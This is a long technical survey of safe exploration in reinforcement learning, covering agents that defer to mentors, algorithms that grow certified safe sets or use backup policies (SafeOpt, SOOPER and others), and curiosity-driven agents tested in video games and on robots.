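A co-author presented the paper on the forum LessWrong, in a post called *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, and readers questioned how far it applies. One pointed out that an agent prepared for every computable universe has to allow for the laws of physics changing tomorrow, which people don't do. The co-author replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

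The objection holds for the proof, which relies on worlds nobody believes in, such as one where the sixth step off the stairs brings endless reward. The theorem no longer covers an agent that gives up its guarantee in such worlds. But that agent still faces the Heaven or Hell problem, which needs only two worlds, and neither has to be strange. A robot that finds an unlabelled valve in a chemical plant may face this problem.

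Another reader, Wei Dai, asked why not simply use a Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward given its beliefs and stops exploring when the risk no longer seems worth it. Cohen and colleagues give an example of such an agent. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never gives a reward. Trying the second action at the very start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try would then be worth at most 0.46, so the agent gives up on the action for good, even if it would eventually have given a reward.

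The author replied to Dai that a Bayes-optimal agent's behaviour depends entirely on its prior, and that almost any policy is optimal for some prior. In Heaven or Hell with even odds, a Bayes-optimal agent that has to press a button just picks one. So Bayes-optimality avoids the theorem but doesn't show that the agent will be safe or learn much.

A third objection, in a draft for the *Alignment Newsletter* posted in the same discussion, seems the most useful for robotics. An agent with a good model can explore where it is unsure of the reward but confident that nothing will go permanently wrong. People do this when they try a new food that they may not like but are fairly sure isn't poisonous. Exploring this way breaks the assumption of a fixed hazard, but it requires the agent to know already which unknowns are harmless, and people learn much of what they know about poison from other people.

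### Asking someone who knows

In the next group of proofs, that knowledge comes from a mentor. At each step, Kosoy's agent can choose its own action or let the mentor act, in which case the agent sees both the action and the result. The mentor must never take an action that enters a trap, and in every state it must take a long-term optimal action with probability greater than some small number ε.

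The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the mentor behaves. At regular intervals it draws one at random according to its current beliefs, as in posterior sampling, and looks up the best action under that hypothesis. Before acting, it checks whether every hypothesis still on the list gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in the present state. If so, the action must be safe, because the mentor never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates to the mentor. It also drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely, since even one of them could keep it delegating forever. Because the agent starts with limited uncertainty and each delegation is expected to reveal at least a certain amount of information, it delegates only a limited number of times.

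The agent plans roughly H = 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Kosoy's limit on regret grows as H^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows as H^(1/4). For H = 10,000, that is about 1,000 points of regret and 10 delegations, ignoring constants. But the constants are large. The regret limit also grows as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so even with ten hypotheses, H must be well over a million before the limit rules out an agent that earns nothing. The proof also requires finitely many states and actions.

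Cohen and colleagues responded to their theorem with an agent called Mentee, which works in any computable environment. It never explores by itself. When it expects to learn a lot by watching the mentor, it is likely to hand over control for a while. Otherwise, it takes the action that looks best given its beliefs. They proved that the probability of deferring goes to zero, and that in the limit Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position. The proof assumes that Mentee initially gave some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy.

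Mentee's guarantee is weaker than Kosoy's in other respects. It sets no limit on how long learning takes, and its comparison starts from wherever Mentee has ended up, so a Mentee in Hell could satisfy it. Only Mentee's exploration is safe, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could destroy itself while exploiting if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

They also tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps where an agent lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, posterior sampling and a third asymptotically optimal agent. Those three kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

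### Asking only in unfamiliar places

A robot never sees exactly the same state twice, so it has to apply the mentor's advice to similar states. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) starts with an agent whose only goal is to avoid disaster. Its payoff at each step is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, and its score is the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of getting through every step safely. If each step is 99.9% safe, the chance of surviving a thousand steps is only 37%. The total extra risk compared with the mentor, and not just the average risk per step, therefore has to go to zero as the planned run gets longer.

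Suppose an agent asks its mentor for help less and less often, so that the share of steps on which it asks shrinks toward zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that in the worst case, any such agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. They divide the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right action, so advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them.

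The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. An example is "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance", where only the distance is unknown, as long as the situations don't all crowd around that distance. The proof also needs an assumption called *local generalisation*:

|μ(s, πᵐ(s)) − μ(s, πᵐ(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, πᵐ(s) is what the mentor would do in state s, and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between s and s′. Using the mentor's advice from a similar state adds only a little risk. If L is 0.02 per centimetre, advice from a state one centimetre away adds at most two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

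The assumption depends on how the agent measures similarity. Two cups a few millimetres apart may be in very different situations if the edge of the table runs between them, so distances based on position alone would be misleading. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must reliably recognise when a state is unlike the ones it has asked about, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem.

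Their later paper extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in worlds with traps and infinitely many states. It does this in three steps, called *reductions* because each turns a harder problem into one already solved:

- They start with a standard learner that predicts the mentor's action and is told the right answer at every step. They change it to ask only at random, on a small share of steps. It makes more mistakes, but a known number of them.
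- They add a familiarity check. If the learner proposes an action and the mentor has chosen that same action in a nearby state, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks, and does what the mentor does. Mistakes can then happen only in familiar states, where local generalisation keeps their cost small.
- They prove that any agent which avoids catastrophe in this sense also earns nearly as much as the mentor, with no change to the algorithm. If its actions hardly change which states it reaches, compared with the mentor's actions, it goes through much the same states and collects much the same rewards.

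Suppose one number is enough to describe the state and the run lasts 10,000 steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent asks roughly 1,000 questions at random and makes about 10 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 1/100 to the risk of going permanently off course, so the total risk is at most about 1/10. An agent that goes off course loses at most one point per step, or 10,000 points in all, so the regret is at most about 1,000.

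If n numbers describe the state, both regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), slower than T. The average regret per step therefore shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), and cutting it tenfold takes on the order of 10^(2n+2) steps. For n = 1 this is 10⁴ steps, or about 11 minutes at the joystick robot's fifteen decisions a second. For n = 10 it is 10²² steps, or about 21 trillion years. The share of steps on which the agent has to ask falls at the same rate as the average regret.

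Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded data could help a lot, because the agent would no longer have to ask questions across the whole space. Still, the theorem shows that an agent can become self-sufficient without resets in a world with traps and infinitely many states, which earlier proofs had left open.

### Matching a mentor is not going beyond one

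In their proof, Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor's policy. If the mentor is far from optimal, the agent learns to be about equally far from optimal. It can do better only by accident, because the algorithm learns only from the mentor's answers and never uses the reward, so it can't discover that another action would have led to a higher reward. The proof works because the agent stays close to the states the mentor would have visited, so the safety limit in this case is also the human prior.

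Mentee observes rewards, and in the grid it beat its mentor. The mentor sometimes wandered past a dispenser by chance, and Mentee could go back and stay there. But the theorem shows only that Mentee will eventually do at least as well as the mentor. Any improvement beyond that comes from the part of its behaviour that has no safety guarantee.

Kosoy's result allows the agent to go furthest, because it measures regret against the best possible policy. It can do this because it assumes that the mentor sometimes takes the optimal action. On the 50-position chain from the previous section, a mentor that chooses at random would almost never reach the end. But it still satisfies both conditions, because it takes the right action half the time at every position and nothing on the chain is a trap. An agent that learns the right action for each position reaches the end every time, using only actions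 that the mentor sometimes takes.

The condition can also hold when the mentor rarely takes the right action, but the guarantees are weaker. If the mentor takes it a thousand times less often, Kosoy's limit on regret grows by a factor of up to about 6, and the limit on delegations by a factor of up to about 180. A mentor with a one in ten thousand chance of playing a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would still meet the condition. But the condition fails if the mentor never takes the right action. A mentor who always places blocks one at a time will never show the agent how to place two at once, and the agent won't try it alone, because it can't become sure that the mentor would.

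*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that optimises freely in familiar situations but avoids anything unprecedented. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of getting −L forever is enough to lower its expected value to −1, at which point a mentor takes over.

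The agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor from time to time to learn. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent is competitive with the best of its mentors on all but about T^(2/3) of the first T steps. The handovers become less frequent, but slowly. With their schedule and a discount factor of 0.99, mentors are still in control about 70% of the time after a million steps.

Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem covers events that a short computer program can recognise. If L is large enough, the agent's own optimising policy never causes such an event before one of the mentors has. Each extra bit in the program doubles the L required. The theorem applies to good and bad events alike, and Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that this also stops the agent from reaching outcomes that need superhuman performance. The agent could still reach an achievement too complicated for a short program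 to recognise, but it could also cause a disaster of the same complexity.

They suggest using more adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that those mentors are safe, but this means someone other than the agent has to explore first. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) instead lets the agent abstain when it is unsure, without a mentor, so it isn't tied to anyone's behaviour. Its guarantee requires all situations to come from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover a robot whose actions determine what it meets next.

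A mentor could also veto the agent's proposals instead of choosing actions for it. The agent could then take actions that the mentor would never have thought of, and Cohen and colleagues prefer this approach wherever the mentor can be trusted to recognise danger. They doubt that mentors can often do so in complex environments. A person may never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it.

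## Exploration inside a region known to be safe

Another group of methods relies on measurements instead of a mentor's judgement. The agent starts with behaviour people already trust, such as a slow gait or a cautious driving policy, and uses its data to estimate which other states, actions or policies are safe. Those it estimates to be safe with high probability form the *safe set*. The agent explores only inside this set, and can enlarge it using what it learns there.

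### Keeping a way back

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) define safety as the ability to return to the starting state. An exploring policy is safe at level δ if a robot recalled at a random moment can return there with probability at least δ. A helicopter learning to fly under such a policy can probably land safely whenever the experiment ends. A level of exactly 1 is usually too strict, because there is nearly always a tiny chance of a crash.

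The agent has to estimate this probability without knowing how the world works, and two shortcuts fail. One is to check that a way back exists in every world the agent considers possible. If the way back is to the left in one of two equally likely worlds and straight ahead in the other, and a wrong turn is fatal, the agent can be certain that a route exists and still have only a 50% chance of taking it.

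The other shortcut is to plan with the average of the possible worlds. Suppose a robot can always climb a slope in one world and never in another, and the two worlds are equally likely. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so ten attempts almost guarantee success. In reality, the robot has a 50% chance of being stuck there, however often it tries.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any policy meets a given safety level is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in all cases. Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that is easier to compute and penalizes every move whose result is uncertain. This makes the algorithm overcautious. In one example, it counted a 20% chance of getting stranded as 40%.

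One test of the algorithm used a simulated Mars rover and real terrain data for an area of 2 km by 1 km. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never leave. An ordinary exploring agent, with no safety limit, did this and reduced the uncertainty of its height map by 3,214 units of entropy in 15,000 steps. When the rover had to keep at least a 98% chance of being able to return, a safety level of 0.98, the reduction was 7,680. It rose to 12,660 at a level of 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70, though 0.70 allows up to a 30% chance that the rover can't return. An agent that applied the 0.98 level to the averaged model did as badly as the one with no safety limit.

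So a safety limit can help an agent explore more, because a stranded rover learns nothing new. But this benefit depends on the terrain having places where the rover can get stranded. Among the three limits, the loosest still allowed the most learning.

### Growing a safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) studies a simpler problem in which one test does not affect the result of another, as with slot machines. Its algorithm, SafeOpt, tunes a setting such as the speed of a robot's gait. Each test gives a noisy score, and the agent must never test a setting whose true score is below a threshold h.

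SafeOpt needs at least one setting that people already know to be safe. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the score of every setting. It also needs a smoothness limit L, the most that the true score can change per unit of distance between two settings. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz constant. If l(x) is the lower bound for a tested setting x, then SafeOpt certifies another setting x′ as safe when

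l(x) − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h

Say the threshold is 2, L is 1 and the lower bound for the first setting is 4.8. The score can fall by at most 1 per unit, so it can't drop below 2 within 2.8 units. SafeOpt adds every setting in that range to the safe set. It can then test the setting 2.8 units away. If the lower bound there turns out to be 3.5, the safe set extends another 1.5 units. If it is 2.1, the set extends only 0.1 units.

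SafeOpt chooses its next test from the safe settings that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set. Of these, it tests the one with the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds. A simpler method would always test the safe setting with the highest upper bound, as UCB1 does with slot machines. Sui and colleagues found that this method can get stuck, because it skips low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set even when better settings lie beyond them.

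They proved that, with high probability, SafeOpt runs no unsafe tests from start to finish and eventually finds a setting within ε of the best one it can safely reach. The number of tests it needs grows with the size of the reachable region and roughly with 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many tests.

### The unsafe gap

SafeOpt can miss safe settings because it cannot safely reach them. Suppose a legged robot walks steadily at up to 1.5 metres per second, falls at speeds between 1.5 and 2, and could run steadily above 2. If SafeOpt starts from a slow walk and adjusts only the speed, it will never discover that the robot can run. As the speed approaches 1.5, the safety score approaches the threshold, so each extension of the safe set is shorter than the last.

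SafeOpt can't jump over the gap either. To certify a speed of 2.1 from a walking speed, it would need a score at the walking speed so high that even the steepest drop L allows would leave the score at 2.1 above the threshold. A score that high would also certify a speed of 1.8, at which the robot falls, so it can't occur if L is correct. Sui and colleagues conclude that no safe algorithm can expect to find the global optimum under these assumptions, and they compare SafeOpt only with the best setting it could reach.

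In the SafeOpt paper's experiments on 100 randomly generated functions, an algorithm with no safety limit found better scores on average than the best SafeOpt could have reached, but it also made a number of unsafe tests. In another experiment, the algorithms recommended films to a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* five stars. SafeOpt suggested *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. The algorithm without a limit moved further from *Return of the Jedi*, suggesting *Star Wars*, *Men in Black*, *A Close Shave* and *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, and the user had rated the last one below the threshold.

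Whether the algorithm can reach a behaviour depends less on its distance from the starting policy than on whether a chain of safe intermediate steps leads there. Two hundred extensions of half a unit each cover 100 units, and the algorithm does not favour settings that people would choose. But it cannot reach a better behaviour even one unit away if every path there crosses something unsafe.

People can sometimes help the robot get past the gap. If they let it adjust its stride as well as its speed, there may be a safe way around. They can also widen the search by showing the robot one safe example of running, which gives SafeOpt a second starting point on the far side. Or they can give the robot a stronger model of how its body works, so that measurements of walking help predict running. All three options require people to know something about the far side.

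*GoSafe* (2021) extends SafeOpt to aim for the global optimum. One way to get closer to that optimum is to interrupt a test partway through. SafeOpt treats a test as one decision with one result, but a robot trying to run makes many decisions every second, so another policy could take over before it falls.

### From settings to sequences of actions

A moving robot also has to travel to the state it wants to test and get back afterwards. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) introduced SafeMDP, which expands a safe set as SafeOpt does and also requires the robot to keep a way back. It covers worlds with finitely many states, where an action taken in a given state always has the same result. Its main test was a rover exploring an unknown map.

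*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes two later methods. In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the guarantees to continuous states, but their method needed someone to reset the system at every time step. ActSafe, from 2025, removed that requirement. It first explores without task reward to learn the dynamics and enlarge the safe set, and then tries to do the task. Its performance guarantee covers only the final policy, so performance during learning can be arbitrarily poor.

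SafeMDP and the work that followed it assumed that a robot lands where it intends to. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption, since a rover can skid and a pushed object can slide in an unexpected direction. Its agent knows how likely each move is to go wrong, but not which places are dangerous. In the version for finitely many states, the agent makes a move only if every place where it might land is safe and it can return safely from there even if it skids. It also keeps a second set of places that may turn out to be safe, and takes measurements near those that lie towards its goal.

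The team compared it with an earlier method that ignores skidding:

| Simulated test | Method | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover on a grid, 80 runs | Earlier method | 35% | 65% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Rover with continuous positions, 425 runs | Earlier method | 42% | 50% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70% | 7% |
| | The same, with shrinking margins | 88% | 10% |
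| Arm pushing unknown objects, 55 runs | Earlier method | 36% | 51% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, less assumed noise | 82% | 4% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, more assumed noise | 76% | 0% |

In the grid test, the rover went where it intended only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally. The version for continuous positions no longer guarantees a way back, so the rover can get stuck in a safe place. To deal with this, another version narrows its error margins by 1% whenever the rover runs out of places to go, down to 1.45 standard deviations. At that point, a state that only just counts as safe has a 7% chance of being unsafe even if the model is correct.

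Shinde and colleagues also had a real robot arm cross a table by pushing aside crisp cans that looked alike but contained different amounts of rock and foam. In both layouts they tried, the arm got across without tipping any can too far. For comparison, an arm that went straight to the goal knocked cans over. The test shows that the method can work on hardware, but not how often it fails.

### A budget and a backup policy

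SOOPER, an algorithm from Wendl and colleagues, lets the agent try actions that nobody has certified as part of a complete plan. It relies on a *backup policy*, a cautious policy that can take over at any time and may come from a simulator or recorded data. The agent also has a budget d for the total cost of an episode, where cost might measure collisions or time spent in a forbidden area.

Before each action, SOOPER asks what would happen if the agent took the action and then let the backup policy finish the episode. It adds three amounts:

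- the cost so far;
- the cost that its learned model predicts for the action and for the backup policy afterwards;
- a surcharge for every uncertain prediction along the way, proportional to the disagreement in the ensemble.

If the total is below the budget, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy acts instead. Say the budget is 10, the agent has used 4, the model predicts 3 more and the surcharge is 2. The total is 9, so the agent takes the action. In a less familiar place the surcharge might be 4, which would bring the total to 11, and the backup policy would take over. (The full formula also discounts later costs.)

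The surcharge works like SOMBRL's bonus but applies to cost, so it makes the estimate pessimistic. Wendl and colleagues proved that a large enough surcharge makes the estimated total cost at least as high as it would be in the worst world that fits the data. As the agent collects data, the surcharge falls and the backup policy takes over less often.

The exploring policy trains inside the learned model, where crashes do no harm. Planning is optimistic, as in SOMBRL, but the bonus for uncertainty can also make a low-reward state worth visiting if learning more about it would lower the penalty for uncertainty and allow the agent to do more later.

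An imagined episode ends as soon as the backup policy would have taken over in reality. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the backup policy would have earned from that point on. The exploring policy therefore learns to stay within the budget whenever it can earn more that way, without a separate penalty for cost. When the team removed these early endings in two simulated tasks, the agent kept incurring high costs because it could not learn from its training that the backup policy would interrupt.

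The paper proves two main theorems. The first is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The second is that regret after N episodes is at most of the order of Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ again measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. The average regret per episode therefore approaches zero for functions that are smooth enough. The corresponding bound for SOMBRL, which has no safety constraint, contains Γ^(3/2) instead of Γ^(7/2). This factor is 10,000 times smaller when Γ is 100, though both results are upper bounds and leave out constants.

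Both theorems assume that the noise follows a bell curve, that the dynamics, reward and cost are smooth with known limits, and that the model's error margins contain the truth. They also need a backup policy that stays within the budget in every world the agent initially considers possible. From any state, this policy must incur no more cost than the best policy that respects the constraint would incur from there.

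This last condition lets the second theorem compare SOOPER with the best constrained policy overall, not just the best reachable one, because it assumes that someone already has a backup policy that can handle the states in the unsafe gap. If the backup policy can steady the legged robot at any moment while it speeds up to a run, the agent can try running a little at a time and learn from each interrupted attempt. But a backup policy that can only walk slowly may not be able to save a robot moving at 1.8 metres per second. If it can't, the condition fails and the gap remains.

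### The race car and other tests

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite delays in its controls and position measurements. The backup policy came from a simulator based on the physics of the car. They ran the training five times with different random seeds. By the end, the car earned about twice the reward of the backup policy, and on average it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. It also improved within the limit when the backup policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving instead of the simulator.

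This is good evidence that the method can work outside a simulator, at least on a small car with a single task. The backup policy was designed to take a cautious route, and a more direct route would score higher, so doubling the reward doesn't show that the car found a new way to drive.

In simulation, SOOPER stayed within the safety limit in all five tasks where the physics differed from those its backup policy was trained on. In another test, it reached the best performance from all three starting backup policies, which varied in caution, so a cautious starting policy doesn't necessarily limit final performance.

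But a good prior policy can make learning much faster by guiding exploration as well as limiting it. In a navigation task with the goal halved in size, agents that had to learn their exploring policy from scratch failed to master the task in 200 episodes, while those that began with a policy trained on the larger goal succeeded. Agents learned more slowly when the backup policy was a hand-written rule that only braked, because braking kept them safe but didn't help them find the goal.

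Wendl and colleagues name two remaining problems. SOOPER learns in episodes, so someone has to return the robot to the start. Its constraint also applies to expected cost rather than to particular states. If a wrecked robot counts as a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, a 1% chance of wrecking the robot is acceptable in every episode, however many there are. Limiting the average may be right for small, repairable damage, but it gives little protection against a trap.

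### Checking a plan in many possible worlds

Adding a penalty to the expected cost can make the agent more cautious than necessary. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a set of sampled models, each a complete guess at the dynamics, adjusted to stay within the error margins of the data so far. The agent may use a policy only if its expected cost stays below a slightly reduced budget in every model. If the car would clear the tyres in nineteen models but hit them in the twentieth, the agent has to find another route.

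The algorithm has no exploration bonus either. It picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that encounter a set minimum of uncertainty. If the most rewarding policy is already informative enough, this requirement changes nothing. When no safe policy can meet it, little is left to learn, and the algorithm stops.

The proof requires at least one sampled world to be close to the real one. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds if the number of samples M satisfies

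M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−d(B²/2 + φ)))

Here d is the number of quantities in the state, B limits how far the true dynamics can differ from the initial model, and φ is never negative and increases as the required match gets closer. For d = 45, B = 1 and δ = 5%, the formula gives at least 18 billion samples. Vignola and colleagues note that the number can be large and that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

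If the assumptions hold, every policy the algorithm tries is safe with high probability, and it stops after a finite number of episodes. Its final policy is nearly as good as the best one connected to the starting policies by a continuous path of safe policies. It can again miss something better across an unsafe gap, here a gap between whole policies. The paper also points out that a wide safety margin can cut a narrow safe path in two, and that a smaller margin can join the pieces. Extra caution can therefore put a better policy out of reach even if that policy is safe.

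In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the algorithm came close to the best possible performance without exceeding the cost limit. On the pendulum, it learned faster than versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes only exploring. The team also ran it on a race car at 60 decisions a second, with three random seeds. For this test, they replaced the sampled worlds with an ensemble of neural networks. The algorithm started from recorded driving and improved while staying within the limit. Cost here was the energy lost in collisions, so the limit allowed some light contact. Like SOOPER, the method needs resets and limits only the expected cost.

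### Can the agent trust its error margins?

All these guarantees depend on numbers that the agent can't fully check. In the SafeOpt example, the lower bound is 4.8 and the threshold is 2. If the designers set L to 1 but the score can fall by 2 per unit, only the first 1.4 units are sure to be safe. SafeOpt still certifies 2.8 units, and at the far end the true score could be as low as −0.8. If the designers cautiously set L to 4, SafeOpt certifies only 0.7 units, and with noisy measurements it may not expand the safe region at all.

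Measurements inside the safe set can show that L is too low, but not that it is high enough, because the steepest drop may lie outside. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* faults most existing methods for adding a critical setting of this kind. Sui and colleagues mention that SafeOpt can work without L, using only the error margins of the Gaussian process. But those margins depend on another smoothness setting, the *length scale*, which determines how much a measurement in one place counts as evidence about another.

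The clearest evidence that this matters comes from Shinde and colleagues, who attribute most of their method's failures and safety violations to badly chosen settings of the Gaussian process. If the length scale is too long, the robot relies on measurements too far from where it took them and does something unsafe. If it is too short, the robot hardly moves. They tried to find the best length scales by measuring the whole environment densely in advance, but the result was still too cautious. A real robot couldn't measure everywhere in advance anyway, because it would have to visit the dangerous places too.

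Some dangers, such as the edge of a table, aren't smooth, so no finite L describes them. Pushing a cup around the middle of the table gives no warning of the edge. In the can-pushing experiments, Shinde and colleagues avoided a similar problem by adding a term to the danger score that rises as the arm approaches an object, so the score changes gradually before contact. This was sensible, but it depended on people knowing in advance that contact was the danger.

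The newer methods replace Gaussian processes with ensembles of neural networks for harder tasks, and the proofs don't cover how reliable those ensembles are. SOOPER's penalty for model uncertainty shows how far theory and practice can differ. With a discount factor of 0.99 and nine quantities in the state, the theorem multiplies the model's uncertainty by about 400, and then by further factors for the noise, the size of the costs and the width of the error margins. In practice, people choose the multiplier. In one simulated task, higher values kept the agent reliably within the limit, while lower values let it collect more reward.

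Still, even imperfect estimates of uncertainty give protection. When Vignola and colleagues applied the cost limit only to the model's average prediction, the agent exceeded the limit in both simulated tasks and had higher costs on the race car. SOOPER also stayed within its limits when the team added random errors of up to a quarter of the maximum to every action, although its proof doesn't cover such errors. But the backup policies in these tests were cautious enough to be safe themselves, so the tests don't show what happens when the backup policy is unsafe.

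SafeOpt's safe set never shrinks, so a fast movement that it certified while a robot's gears were new would stay in the set after the gears wore down, even if the movement was no longer safe.

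## Simulator experiments with curiosity and novelty

Most experiments with curiosity and novelty took place in video games and other simulators, without mentors, safe sets or backup policies. Worn gears and wrong error margins matter much less in a video game, where an agent that dies starts again a moment later. The experiments relied on up to three advantages: failure did no lasting harm, many copies of an agent could practise at once, and the program could save a state and return to it later. How much of a result a robot could reproduce depends on which of these advantages the method needs.

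### Paying for surprise

An *intrinsic reward* is a bonus that an agent gives itself for novelty, surprise or expected learning, separate from the task's reward. In the simplest curiosity methods, the agent predicts what its next action will do and receives a bonus that grows with its prediction error. As a place becomes familiar, the error and the bonus shrink, so the agent moves on to unfamiliar places.

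If the agent had to predict every pixel of an image, leaves moving in the wind could keep it watching forever. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, therefore have it predict a compressed description of the image, φ(s). Two networks learn together. An *inverse model* looks at φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁) and guesses which action the agent took in between. The leaves don't help with this guess, so φ can leave them out. A *forward model* takes φ(sₜ) and the action and predicts φ(sₜ₊₁). The bonus is

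(η/2) · ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

where φ̂ is the forward model's prediction and η sets the size of the bonus.

The team tested this in a nine-room maze from the game *Doom*, with a reward only at the goal. When the shortest route took 270 steps, the curious agent learned to reach the goal every time, and the same learning method without curiosity never did. At 350 steps, with only three runs per method, the curious agent succeeded twice and an agent that predicted pixels always failed.

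In *Super Mario Bros.*, with no reward from the game, the agent crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. Dying sent it back to the start, which it could already predict, so dying earned it little curiosity reward. It got no further than a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. Each failed jump ended the attempt, so the agent never saw that there was anything on the other side.

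Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments with curiosity as their only reward. They also removed the signal that an episode had ended, which made death "just another transition to the agent". In 75% of the Atari games, the best version of the agent scored more points than one acting at random. In *Super Mario Bros.*, increasing the number of parallel copies of the game from 128 to 2,048 let the agent find 11 levels. An agent that controlled both paddles in Pong learned to keep the ball in play so long that the emulator broke.

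Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers arrange them so that new sights lead towards the goal. If so, the environment contains a human prior even when the agent has none. Kitchens aren't designed this way, and the most surprising event there for a curious robot may be a stack of plates falling.

Prediction-error curiosity doesn't need saved states, so a single robot could use it, though it would learn slowly. Harmless failure is harder to replace. These agents learned to avoid death by dying many times, and dying earned them little curiosity reward only because the game restarted them somewhere familiar. A robot that falls down a flight of stairs may be too damaged to try again.

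### The noisy television

A prediction error can also come from noise. The standard example is a television showing random images, which an agent that rewards itself for surprise might watch forever. Burda and colleagues tested this by adding a television to a maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. The agents learned far more slowly, though with enough time they sometimes still learned to reach the goal. Pathak's compressed description can leave out the leaves because the agent doesn't affect them, but it can't safely leave out the television, because the agent's actions can change what it shows.

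Disagreement between models, the measure that MaxInfoRL uses, resists this problem better. Suppose an agent predicts the toss of a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every toss, however many the agent has seen. If several models each estimate the average from their own n tosses, the standard deviation of their estimates is 0.5/√n, which is 0.05 after 100 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000. Real networks don't follow this formula exactly, and a television with complicated pictures could still distract an agent for a long time before its models agree.

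Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, kept prediction error but changed what the agent has to predict. They create a neural network f with random weights and never train it. A second network, f̂, learns to copy f's output on the images the agent has seen. The bonus for an image x is

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The copy matches f well on familiar images and poorly on new ones. The output of f is not random, because the same image always produces the same output. A television that never repeated a picture could presumably still attract this agent, since every picture would be new.

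The team compared the two kinds of bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of correct actions apart. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. The agent that predicted the results of its actions ended up going back and forth between two rooms, because it could never tell whether its next step would take it across the boundary. Its unreliable controls had distracted it in the same way as the television. Many robots have similarly unreliable control of every joint.

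The agent trained with random network distillation scored higher than the average person, and one run visited all 24 rooms of the first level. Most of the experiments used 128 parallel copies and almost two billion frames. At thirty frames a second, one robot would need about two years to collect that many. The agent was poor at long-term planning. The level has four keys and six doors, and the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors. It usually used them earlier, on doors that gave an immediate reward.

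### Attracted to danger

Burda and colleagues found that the agent explored more rooms when its curiosity bonus ignored "game over". They compare it to a player who tries a risky jump into a secret room, for whom the only real consequence of failure is replaying the beginning. They describe this as a natural way to explore in a simulator, and it depends entirely on failure being harmless.

After the agent had collected the rewards it had learned to get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates and got on and off disappearing bridges. The team suggests this may be because dangerous states are hard to reach and survive, so the agent has seen them less often than safe ones. If this is right, a novelty bonus tends to reward dangerous states more than safe ones, even when the designers don't intend it.

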